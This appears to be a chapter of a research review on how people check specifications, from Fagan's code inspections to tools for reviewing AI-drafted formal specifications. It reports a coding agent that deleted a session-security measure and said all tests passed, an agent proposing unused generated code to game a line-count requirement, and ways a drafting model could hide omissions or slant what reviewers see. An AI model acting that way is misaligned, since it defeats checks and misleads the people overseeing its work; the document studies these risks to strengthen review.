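Most participants in the reading experiments worked alone and could not question the specification's author. Engineering teams can spread a review over several days, call in the author and give each reviewer a different task. They have had review procedures like these since the 1970s, so the older evidence is about documents that people wrote.

### Inspection by a team

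At IBM, Michael Fagan developed the best-known review procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) recommends a team of four: a moderator, preferably from another project, and the people who design, code and test the program. After an introduction, each member studies the design alone. The team then meets, and one member, usually the coder, explains the design in their own words, covering every piece of logic at least once. When someone finds an error, the moderator notes it and the team moves on without looking for a solution. The designer corrects the errors afterwards, and the moderator checks each correction. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

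Much of the benefit probably comes from the explanation, because a programmer can accept a sentence that leaves something open but will struggle to explain how to implement it.

The procedure is slow. For systems software, Fagan suggests covering a design at a rate equivalent to 130 lines of finished code an hour. He limits sessions to two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that, and allows two sessions a day. A team therefore covers about 520 lines a day, not counting preparation.

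Fagan describes an insurance program of 4,439 statements, written at Aetna in 1975. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use found none, so inspection caught 82% of the errors found. Most of the logic errors were omissions. This is more encouraging than the laboratory results, since omissions are the faults that readers of a specification seem most likely to miss. But this was a single program, and the 82% doesn't account for errors that nobody noticed.

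In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) reported universal agreement that inspections find defects, but were unsure whether inspections repay their cost.

### Giving each reader a different task

In Fagan's procedure, everyone looks for every kind of error. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether reviewers do better when each has a narrower task. Their participants were 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported it in a paper with the same title.

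Each team inspected a 24-page specification for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control. Both had an overview in English, but most of the rest was in a formal notation based on tables. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, and had planted none of them. Reviewers read alone for up to two hours, then met as a team to compile a list of faults.

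The teams used one of three methods:

- **Ad hoc:** Reviewers received a list of fault types and decided for themselves how to search.
- **Checklist:** Every reviewer worked through the same detailed questions, drawn from industrial checklists.
- **Scenarios:** Each reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

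The table shows the average share of known faults on the teams' final lists.

| Participants and specification | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in all four rows, and the advantage was statistically significant in both groups. Teams using scenarios found more faults than teams using the checklist, even though the scenarios covered only about half as many of the faults. Checklists, the usual method in industry, did no better than letting reviewers work without a set method. However, each average for the professionals comes from only two inspections.

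The meetings produced no net gain in faults found. Among the professionals, they revealed 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but lost 6.7% that a reviewer had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that some reviewers forgot a fault or could not reconstruct it, and that others let colleagues talk them out of it. The specifications' authors did not attend, though in practice they normally would. An author can answer questions but may also want the document approved.

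An independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), used the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped, though it confirmed that the meetings did not help. Assigned tasks are therefore promising but unproven. They may suit AI-written drafts fairly well, because a reviewer assigned only to look for missing functions has a reason to keep searching after finding that everything on the page is true.

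Even the reviewers with the best average in the table failed to list 43% of the known faults after two hours of reading and a meeting. Most reviews of AI-written specifications are probably less thorough.

### Specifications for coding agents

In spec-driven development, a developer and a coding agent agree on a specification, usually written in ordinary language, before the agent writes any code. For a booking website, one document might state that customers can cancel up to 24 hours in advance, a second might describe the database and pages, and a third might list the tasks in order. The agent typically drafts all three, a person approves them, and the agent then carries out the tasks.

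Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public code repositories. Almost all of the repositories had added their first such file in 2025 or later. Specifications used to take so much work to write that most projects didn't start with one. An agent can now draft one in minutes, but people still read at the same speed.

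The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed discussions on Reddit. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with a specification, but that planning and review took more effort. They agreed that a specification should record intent, though many also included implementation details. These details may help the agent, but they give the reviewer more to read and go out of date as the code changes. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found a similar emphasis in 85 plan files, of which 54 contained implementation steps and 46 listed files or locations in the code. These plan files may not be typical, because 66 of them came from a single repository.

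The most detailed evidence about who writes specifications comes from a university course in Brazil. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application with coding agents. The pairs had to write a dated specification for each part before writing the code, so that they would stay in control of what the agent built.

According to the project records, agents wrote 69% of the 277 specifications, sometimes from a prompt of a few words. Their median length was 677 words, compared with 197 for specifications whose authorship the students had not declared, some of which agents may also have written. One specification in seven entered the repository with the code it described, so nobody can tell from the record whether it guided the code or the agent produced both at once. Students later revised about 12% of the specifications.

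A low revision rate could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them closely, and the records don't show which. The students' own assessments are not reassuring, since only 39% thought they could write down what a system must do, with criteria that someone could check, and only 36% thought they could judge whether generated code was correct. A professional team with more than a week would presumably be more careful.

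Approving a specification often means that nobody will check the code closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers check an agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent will follow the plan, and treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is right. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who had a strong plan stopped monitoring their agents, and one described leaving them to run "for days without interruption". Some developers in the same research also said that planning had taught them how the features should work and had solved many problems before any code existed. A developer who has argued over a plan with an agent understands it better than one who receives it finished, but may also be readier to approve it because of the effort they put in.

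In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the options for approving a plan also set how closely the user will supervise what follows, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). One option lets the agent edit files without asking, while another has the user review each edit. The handbook warns readers not to approve a plan "because it is long or confident", which suggests that its author expects some of them to do so. *SDAD* (2026), a proposed workflow for companies, has a stricter formal rule. Agents may draft requirements and point out ambiguities, but a person must sign off before the requirements are frozen, although a signature does not show how well that person understood them.

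### A specification as detailed as the program

Human review of specifications saves effort only if the specification is easier to check than the code. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez disputes that it is easier. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published a specification and invited people to have their own agents build the program from it in any programming language.

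Gonzalez argues that the document is really code in another form. It lists the fields of each record with their types, and some sections are pseudocode. Its rule for retrying a failed task is a formula:

delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

The delay is in milliseconds and the default maximum is five minutes, so the program waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and five minutes from the sixth failure on. A reviewer has to do the same arithmetic whether the formula appears in a specification or in a program. Deciding whether five minutes is a sensible maximum requires knowing about the service the program calls, and neither the specification nor the program provides that information.

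Even this much detail was not enough to produce a working program. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program ran without error messages but made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty repository. She concludes that a specification precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code or something very like it.

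One attempt, with one agent and one language, can't show whether the specification or the agent was at fault. Gonzalez also reports that the specification is a sixth as long as the version of the program that OpenAI supplied. If the specification had been sufficient, a reviewer would have had five-sixths less to read, which would be considerably less work even if every line were as hard to read as a line of code.

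Her argument is strongest when the specification alone determines the program, so it has to include every detail somebody cares about. A specification for a verifier can leave many more details undecided. The two-clause sorting specification doesn't specify how to sort, so a simple routine and a fast, complicated one can both satisfy it. But such a specification guarantees only the properties it states. For an application with hundreds of small rules about what users should see, the shorter document may be short because it omits most of those rules.

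An O'Reilly article responds to the complaint that detailed specifications are wasted effort. It argues that total effort is usually lowest somewhere between a vague prompt and a full formal specification. In this approach, a team writes down its goal, some examples, what it doesn't want and how it will recognise success, then turns as much of this as it can into tests. A test applies the same condition every time, whereas a tired reviewer may not. The right amount of detail depends on the work, and a routine data conversion needs more than exploring a new product idea.

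This answers part of Gonzalez's objection, because a partial specification with tests can be much shorter than the program. But people still have to decide whether the tests describe what they want. The article acknowledges this and treats reviewing the specification as separate work that teams often don't count. It recommends asking a second agent to look for contradictions in the draft and for programs that would meet the written criteria but violate the intent. It also recommends deleting detailed plans once the code exists, so that agents don't follow outdated instructions.

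A second O'Reilly article goes further and suggests that specification and testing can probably replace code review, which it calls an expensive way of catching relatively minor problems. Fagan's figures for Aetna don't fit that description, although he was measuring a much more demanding kind of review than most teams do today. If teams stop reading code, any behaviour that neither the specification nor the tests cover will reach users without anyone having looked at it.

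The students' assignment shows how a partial specification can fail when an executable check perfectly enforces a weak requirement. The assignment required at least 100,000 lines of code, as counted by a standard tool. The instructors presumably wanted a substantial application. Three teams reached the target, all by adding generated code that their applications never used. One team's agent had proposed this. The instructors noticed because some files repeated the same few lines thousands of times.

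### What reviewers found in a verified system

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes in unusual detail the review of AI-written formal specifications. Tobias Philipp, an engineer at a German security company, had AI agents build programs that check the answers of automated solvers, and no human read the agents' proofs or code. Verification tools and security analyses rely on these solvers to show, for example, that no attack of a certain kind exists.

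A human reviewed each specification to judge whether it matched his intent, and other agents tried to find counterexamples to it. Once a specification had passed, it was frozen, and the software blocked changes from the agents that had to implement it. An agent that found a specification unworkable could report this but could not rewrite it.

The human had to review about 5,100 lines, roughly half in the proof assistant Isabelle and half in a version for the Rust verifier Verus that mirrored it line by line. This was around 4% of the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents had written. Even so, at Fagan's rate for designs, a team would need about ten working days of meetings to review them, and dense definitions may well take longer than ordinary code.

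One of the reviewed specifications defined the meaning of programs in an intermediate language that Verus uses. Philipp's system relied on this definition to check that Verus had translated each program correctly. The definition failed four of six independent reviews, even though the tool built on it had reported complete success in every round. Reviewers found that the definition allowed false assumptions and confused names that should have been distinct. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed an input that two components interpreted differently, and the system certified a false result. The agents fixed the fault and kept the example as a permanent test.

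These reviewers had to produce a specific case in which the definition went wrong, and anyone could check that case afterwards. None of them approved or rejected the text from reading alone. The agents that wrote the definition also had tests, all of which passed.

Reviews also exposed mistakes in specifications that people had written and published. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for giving problems to one common type of solver, the definition of one operation has a misplaced parenthesis and doesn't parse. Another passage, about converting a string of bits into a decimal number in computer format, gives different results from a leading solver on 12,867 inputs if a reader takes its indices literally. In both cases the intended meaning was clear enough for the agents to implement. Human readers may well have corrected these mistakes in their heads without noticing, as readers of the library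 specification in Z could supply a missing fact about books.

Philipp also planted defects to test the system's defences. The verified checkers held up, but some of the tools that enforced the process had gaps, which he then closed. One of the frozen specifications still has a different weakness. It requires every answer the checker accepts to be right, but it doesn't require the checker to accept every right answer, so a checker that rejected everything would meet it. For most purposes this errs on the safe side, and Philipp knew about it, but he notes that only human review of the specification can decide whether it matters.

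The account is limited as evidence about human reviewers because it doesn't separate the faults the human found from those that agents found. Agents with separate contexts seem to have done the "independent" reviews of the intermediate language. All the agents came from one family of models, so they could have shared blind spots. Philipp says his reports of the process show what happened, not how often it happens. They do show that several rounds of determined review can find faults in a specification that has passed its automatic checks. The need for six rounds also suggests that a single approval might provide little assurance.

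### Faults that reached published work

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, of which three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and 11 were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the operating system and the network. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

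Specifications therefore accounted for about a fifth of these bugs. The proportion could differ for AI-written systems, since experts had written these specifications with great care. The eleven connecting bugs are also relevant to specification review. A proof about a distributed system assumes that messages and files behave in certain ways, and a reviewer who reads only the main theorem may not ask whether the surrounding code makes those assumptions true. Nothing suggests that any of the bugs were deliberate.

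A mathematical example from late 2025 was also an honest mistake, this time in the requirement. Erdős problem 124 asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain given numbers, with restrictions on how often each power may appear. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a version of it in Lean, and early reports announced that the system had solved an open problem posed by Paul Erdős.

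The proof was valid, but it proved an easier statement than the one mathematicians had been working on. The easier version allowed the sums to include the zeroth power of each number, which is 1, and this makes it much easier to fill gaps. The harder version excludes small powers and adds a condition about common factors. Terence Tao traced the discrepancy to Erdős's own papers. The problem appeared in three of them, and two omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result.

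Lean had checked the proof against the formal statement, and the formal statement matched a published wording. That wording had been available since the 1990s, and apparently nobody had noticed that it made the problem easy. It isn't certain which version Erdős had in mind in the later papers. The AI's unexpectedly short proof exposed the issue by giving people a reason to reread the question. A developer might likewise recheck the specification when a proof is surprisingly easy.

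### A standard that may have been weak by design

In all these cases, people made mistakes or took shortcuts. Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-known case of a published specification that may contain a deliberate weakness. It is a method for generating random numbers, which computers need to create encryption keys. The US standards agency NIST published it in 2006 as one of several recommended generators, after standards committees reviewed it.

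The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of mathematical curve on which points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number s, its internal state. In simplified form, each step works as follows:

1. Compute sQ and output most of the digits of its horizontal coordinate.
2. Compute sP and use its horizontal coordinate as the next secret state.

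Somebody who sees the output can try all the possibilities for the missing digits and recover sQ. Normally this doesn't help, because getting from sQ to s is too hard. But suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. Multiplying sQ by e then gives

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret state, and with it all the later output. To everyone else, the points look like any other pair.

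Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out publicly in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had chosen the points for this purpose. The standard gave no evidence that the creators of its points had picked them at random, although it described how users could generate their own. In 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had written the standard and engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2014.

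The design permits a hidden key, whoever generated the points could have kept one, and the standard offered no way to rule this out. The agency is widely believed to have kept such a key, but this is an inference. Nobody outside the agency has published the number e for the standard's points, and finding it from the points alone should be infeasible.

Reviewers had the complete specification, including the two points it used as constants. They noticed some lesser faults, and around the time of publication cryptographers showed that the output was slightly biased. A program proved to implement the standard exactly would have been just as exposed. The standard lacked a requirement that nobody, including its designers, be able to predict the output. Reading the algorithm more slowly would not have revealed whether the designers met that requirement, because the answer depended on how they had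 chosen the constants. A reviewer would have had to ask where the constants came from and refuse to approve the standard without an answer that others could check.

In a smaller but clear case of deception, one student team rewrote its repository's history so that its specifications appeared to predate the code. A reviewer who relied on the dates would have believed that the team had planned carefully. The researchers discovered the change because GitHub, the hosting service, keeps a log of such rewrites that the students could not edit.

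## Checks that help reviewers find a wrong specification

The reviewers of Philipp's system backed their objections with specific cases that anyone could check. Several newer aids are meant to give ordinary reviewers similar evidence, such as a short case to accept or reject, or a wrong program that meets the specification. In other approaches, a second model describes the draft, or a person writes the specification. The errors each approach can find depend partly on how much of the check the drafting model controls.

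### Judging cases instead of formulas

People who can't say which of several formulas is right can often say whether a particular case is acceptable. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK on this difference. It works in six steps:

1. The user describes what they want in ordinary language.
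2. A model writes several candidate specifications, usually about four.
3. PICK computes cases on which the candidates disagree and shows the user two at a time.
4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure".
5. An accepted case counts in favour of every candidate that allows it and against every candidate that forbids it. A rejected case counts against the candidates that allow it, but not in favour of the others.
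6. PICK drops any candidate with two votes against it, and stops when one supported candidate is left, or none.

One version of PICK handles regular expressions, which are patterns that define what text a program should accept. In a sample run, the user asks for an expression that matches Unix file paths. The table shows which of four candidate expressions match each string.

| String | User | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
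|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accepts | match | no match | no match | match |
| ../a/ | accepts | no match | match | no match | match |
| /a | accepts | match | no match | no match | match |
| // | rejects | match | no match | no match | no match |
| Votes against | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Candidate 3 drops out after the second string, candidate 2 after the third and candidate 1 after the fourth, which leaves candidate 4. The user never has to read a regular expression, but the result depends on the user's verdicts. Unix systems generally accept // as a name for the top directory, so a user who wanted every valid path should have accepted it. Candidates 1 and 4 would then both have remained.

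Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people with programming experience recruited online. They used four problems about regular expressions and three about access-control policies, which state who may do what in a computer system. Each condition had 50 participants. A control group picked from a list of candidates without help. The other groups judged cases, with or without the list in view. The table shows how many reached the right answer.

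| Problem | List only | Cases and list | Cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better than the control group on words, dates and the accounting policy. Only the group without the list did significantly better on times, and only the group with the list did so on the grading policy. The differences for variable names and the technology policy were not significant.

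The word problem asked for words of at least two letters with a b in every even position. In the control group, 19 of the 50 people chose an expression that accepts only words with an even number of letters. It looks right, but testing it on "aba" exposes the error, because it rejects that valid word. None of the 13 people in the group who said they used regular expressions regularly got both the word problem and the date problem right.

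Some of the gain on dates may reflect a greater readiness to reject. Participants were right if they eliminated every candidate, which a few careless verdicts can also do. In the access-control experiment, where a right policy was always available, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate all the policies. Wrongly rejecting everything is at least the safer error for reviewers with an affirmation bias. A PICK user left with no policy has to revise the request, whereas many in the control group finished with a policy that was slightly wrong.

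For temporal logic, the cases were sequences of coloured lights. The candidates were right and wrong formulas that people trained in the logic had written in Greenman and colleagues' studies. Fifty PICK users, who weren't expected to know any temporal logic, found the right formula 56% of the time. The trained people had been right 43% of the time in one study and 44% in the other. The comparison favours PICK because the trained people had to write a formula, while PICK users only had to recognise acceptable behaviour, and the right formula was always among the candidates. PICK's advantage was statistically clear on only one of the three problems, "red is on in exactly one state". For that problem, a single sequence with two red states exposes the wrong answer described earlier.

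### An omission that every candidate shares

PICK takes its cases mainly from disagreements between candidates. Suppose a similar tool had three specifications for sorting. One requires increasing order, one requires decreasing order, and one requires increasing order without repeats. None requires the output to contain the input's items, so all three accept an empty list as the output for 3, 1, 3. The tool could show users 1, 3, 3 or 3, 3, 1, because the specifications disagree about those outputs, but it would not select the empty list this way. If a single candidate remains and needs more support, PICK also samples cases that the candidate allows or forbids, which could include the empty list by chance. Users can add their own cases, but they would have to think of the empty list themselves.

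A drafter could therefore hide an omission by repeating it in every candidate. Taking candidates from several models, or mechanically altering one candidate, makes this harder, but models can share a misconception, as Prasad and colleagues point out. Their method works only in languages where a computer can always decide whether two specifications are equivalent. This isn't possible in Dafny or Lean, although a tool could still search for disagreements without a guarantee of finding them.

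*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that lists every temporal formula up to a given size that fits the user's answers so far, rather than relying on a handful of drafts. The program compares its current guess with a rival and asks the user about a sequence that one allows and the other forbids. In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. At one point, the program guesses that every pickup has a later delivery. That guess allows the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, so the program asks about it, and the user's rejection rules out the guess.

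The program found the right formula for all 36 targets when it compared every rival. Where any sequence of events was possible, it needed an average of about six questions beyond the ten starting examples. A drafter cannot keep the right formula off the list if it is small enough to be included. But the "user" in these experiments was a simulation that labelled every sequence correctly. The program discards any formula that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake by a real person would remove the right formula. PICK normally requires two votes before removing a formula.

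### Describing the specification without seeing the request

Back-translation gives the reviewer a second account of the specification from a model that did not draft it. In claimcheck, a tool built by Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the requirement. Another model, the judge, compares that description with the requirement and reports any difference. For the array specification that removes the wrong end, the first model wrote that the result contains every element except the last. The judge only had to detect the mismatch with the requirement, which was to remove the first element.

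Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal specification, written in Dafny or the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In about a third of the pairs, they rewrote the specification without changing its meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by spotting edits. They measured macro recall, the average of the rates at which the method accepts faithful specifications and disputes unfaithful ones.

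They compared claimcheck with a single model call that includes both texts. In an informed version, the call also includes the list of harmless rewrites and common faults that claimcheck's judge uses.

| Language | Single call | Informed single call | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

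Most of the gain came from accepting more faithful specifications, which saves reviewers from false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck caught fewer faults, disputing 88.4% of the faulty statements compared with 95.9% for the informed single call. Suppose 150 of 1,000 Lean statements are faulty. At these rates, the informed call would let through about 6 faulty statements and dispute about 250 good ones, while claimcheck would let through about 17 and dispute about 107. A team that has a person examine every dispute might prefer the informed call, but claimcheck might work better if reviewers start ignoring frequent warnings.

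When the model describing the specification could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. This suggests a reason to distrust a drafting model's explanation of its own specification. The drafter has seen the request, so even without trying to mislead, it may describe what the user asked for instead of what the clauses say.

The benefit depends on the judge. With two weaker judges, claimcheck scored between 6 and 28 points higher than the plain single call. With the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it scored within a point of the informed single call in every language. These comparisons used a variant of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formal text. With the original judge, that variant had done slightly worse than the standard version. Still, separating the two steps may add little as judges improve. Amster and colleagues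 also cite an earlier experiment in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct comparison on Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people. The faults in those statements were presumably more natural than the ones planted in claimcheck's benchmark.

Back-translation can miss some errors. The describing model sees the drafter's names, so a condition called "isSorted" could mislead it much as it misleads a person. Using neutral names and removing comments would help, as long as the model also receives the definitions. A description can also describe each clause accurately without mentioning that two assumptions contradict each other, which is how the statement about Fresnel integrals passed its check. Finally, the description needs to be compared with a requirement that the drafter did not write, because otherwise both texts could contain the same misreading.

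Fixed rules can replace a model for part of the work of describing a program. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, translate Python programs into structured English mostly by rule, so the translation can't easily hide an odd detail. Two programmers examined about 200 bugs from each of two models and judged that just over 80% were visible in the English. But the programmers already had the failing tests, so users might not notice all the bugs they saw. A model highlights suspicious lines so that users don't have to read everything. If the model that wrote the program also chose the highlights, it could draw attention to harmless lines.

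### Trying to break the specification

Some checks on a specification are mechanical. A vacuity check tests whether a property holds for a trivial reason. For example, the earlier formula about a blinking red light holds in a system whose light never comes on, and a vacuity check would show that the part about blinking made no difference. Amster and colleagues cite work from 2001 on this problem. For the specification of a function, a solver can look for an input that meets the precondition, or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. These checks don't take into account what the specification was meant to say, so they catch only specifications that would be useless for almost any purpose.

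A mutation check makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with >, and tries to verify each altered version against the specification. If an altered program behaves wrongly but still verifies, the specification is weak. Failure to verify is less informative, because the old proof may not fit the new program. Small changes can also miss a weakness. For example, a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order also permits an empty list. Reversing a comparison in the sorting routine usually puts the output in the wrong order, so the specification could pass many such checks without revealing this flaw.

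An attacker who can write any program will find the empty list more easily. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used such attackers to build formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and requests from public Python projects. For each specification, independent AI auditors tried to write a wrong program that still verified, and looked for correct behaviour that the specification forbade. Auditors then wrote sets of programs, labelled each one right or wrong, and ran the verifier to see whether the right ones verified and the wrong ones failed. A mechanical check also confirmed that the original faulty code no longer verified.

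When an attack succeeds, a person only has to decide whether the program does something unacceptable. A failed attack shows less, because the auditors may not have thought of the right program. Ma and colleagues therefore describe their auditors' verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote its own specifications from the bug reports and the existing code, and three auditors judged each one. Only 56% passed. In about 4% of cases, the auditors found that a faulty program could satisfy the specification on the functions it covered. The more common problem, in about 42%, was that the specification covered too few functions. For example, a payroll fix might require changes to both the overtime calculation and the payslip, while the specification describes only the overtime calculation. An auditor who looked for faults only in the written clauses would pass it. Auditors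 therefore need to start from the whole request and look for wrong behaviour that no clause mentions.

Unlike most reviewers, these auditors also had a known correct fix for each task, and the audit's criteria refer to how the corrected code behaves. For a new feature, they would have to work out the right behaviour from the request, and could misread it just as the drafter did.

### A specification written without the tests

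Reviewers can also challenge a draft with an independent specification. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses one to detect programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. In one such task, the description asked an agent to keep a security measure that gives a user's session a new identifier, but somebody had altered the tests to contradict the description. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed.

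SpecGuard uses three agents. The first writes an executable Lean specification from the task description and the code. The second translates the tests into Lean. The third connects the specification to the translated tests, and Lean checks whether they contradict each other. The first agent can't see the tests because it might copy the faults in them that SpecGuard is meant to find, just as a specification written from buggy code can copy the bug.

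Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of real programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. This table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside those of a judge that gave the majority verdict of five model calls.

| Result | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks that it wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered tasks that it called inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
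| Original tasks that it wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard flagged 57% of the altered tasks and produced a Lean proof of the contradiction for 51%. It missed fewer contradictions than the judge largely because it could return an inconclusive result, which is useful only if someone follows up on those cases. Of 22 contradictions that arose naturally in public projects, SpecGuard found nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

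The proofs show that two formal texts conflict, but a conflict could come from a bad translation. The researchers inspected specifications behind 60 successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In each run, the same model played all three roles. Separating the agents therefore kept the tests from influencing the specification, but it couldn't remove a misreading that the model tends to repeat. SpecGuard also relies on the task description being trustworthy.

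A reviewer who borrowed this method to check a drafted specification would have to ask whether the draft allows any output that the independent version forbids. SpecGuard checks for contradictions, and a weak specification needn't contradict a good one. For example, an ordinary sorting routine satisfies both the ordering clause and a full sorting specification. Checking what the draft allows can be practical for small problems. On 187 tasks from Ye and colleagues' Lean benchmark, Lean proved 96% of SpecGuard's specifications equivalent to the human-written ones.

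### Having a person write the specification

A person can also write the specification and leave only the program and the proof to a model. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, designed a language for this arrangement. The programmer writes only constraints. The model must then prove that the constraints allow at least one output for every permitted input, that they allow no more than one, and that its program produces it. If o₁ and o₂ are two outputs for the same input x, the rule against ambiguity is

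precondition(x) ∧ spec(x, o₁) ∧ spec(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂.

The Djinnlang specification for finding the largest number in a list has the same two conditions as the complete version of MaxCorrect. Without the condition that the result be in the list, many results would be valid, so no one could honestly prove uniqueness. The ordering clause has the same problem because it also allows many outputs. The uniqueness check catches this kind of omission, which readers tend to miss, without anyone having to think of the empty list.

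A specification can still be unambiguous and wrong. "Return the smallest number" has exactly one answer for every non-empty list, as does "return an empty list". The rule applies only where the precondition holds, so a precondition that is too narrow can leave many inputs unspecified without breaking the rule. A programmer who doesn't care about the order of the two Smiths must still choose an order before Djinnlang will produce a program.

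Henniger and colleagues wrote Djinnlang's own translator this way, in 4,088 lines of specification. They found four bugs in their draft, each time because the model could not prove something that turned out to be false. They encourage programmers to state the same intention in several ways so that mistakes produce contradictions. In one specification for printing numbers, a programmer who typed 100 instead of 10 would violate a redundant line requiring each character to be a digit. Such redundancy is most valuable when the person writes it, because extra clauses from a model may all repeat the same misunderstanding.

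The rule lets the model control how fast the program runs. On one set of hard Sudoku puzzles, two models' verified programs took 0.13 and 47.8 seconds after each model had tried to optimise its own. A hostile model could write a correct program that was deliberately slow on certain inputs. The arrangement also doesn't guarantee that people write the whole specification themselves. Djinnlang lets programmers use a model to help with it. A model drafted the specifications for the Sudoku program and two other test programs, and the researchers then checked those specifications carefully.

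### What each approach asks of a person

The approaches differ in the skill they demand, and in what has to come from outside the drafting model.

| Approach | What a person does | What should be independent of the drafter | What a drafter could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete cases | Accepts or rejects short examples | The candidates and the choice of cases | An omission that all the candidates share |
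| Back-translation | Supplies the requirement and examines disputes | The requirement, the description and the judge | Faults behind misleading names; contradictory assumptions |
| Attack by others | Decides whether a program or output is wrong | The attacker or the second specification | Behaviour that the attacker doesn't consider |
| Human authorship | Writes the formal specification | The whole specification | Nothing in the specification, though the program may be slow |

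Judging concrete cases requires the least knowledge of formal languages. In the temporal-logic experiment, the median user who found the right formula judged between 8 and 16 cases, depending on the problem. But each case has to be small enough to judge. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries partly because checking a query's result can mean searching whole tables. Having a person do the writing requires the most skill and gives the most independence, but that person can still forget a clause.

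Back-translation and attacks can run without a person until they find something. Using a different model for them may reduce shared mistakes, although it brought no extra benefit in Sion and April's experiment. If the drafting model selects which cases, disputes or failed attacks reach the reviewer, it can leave out those that count against its draft.

The approaches catch different faults, so a team may gain from combining them. For a list of numbers, a uniqueness check would reject the ordering clause without taking up a reviewer's time. It would accept a specification that sorts in decreasing order, but back-translation would probably catch that if the requirement asked for increasing order. If the requirement said only "sort this list", someone would have to look at an example output such as 3, 3, 1 and decide whether it was what they wanted.

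## Whether specifications are easier to judge than prose

AI may still be able to persuade reviewers when it writes specifications instead of prose, but the switch could be worthwhile if people judge specifications better than prose. The clearest test would be to give the same people the same content in both forms and count the faults they find. No such experiment has been found.

Siu and colleagues came closest to testing whether specifications are easier to judge than prose. In their capture-the-flag game, participants were about as accurate with formulas as with English text. But the English was a line-by-line translation of the formula, so it lacked the summary, emphasis and reasons found in ordinary prose.

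Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, tested controlled English, a subset of English in which every sentence has one exact logical meaning. A typical sentence is "Every developer is a person." Their 20 participants found controlled English faster and easier to learn and understand than other formal languages for documenting software. The study compared only formal languages, so it doesn't show how controlled English compares with ordinary prose.

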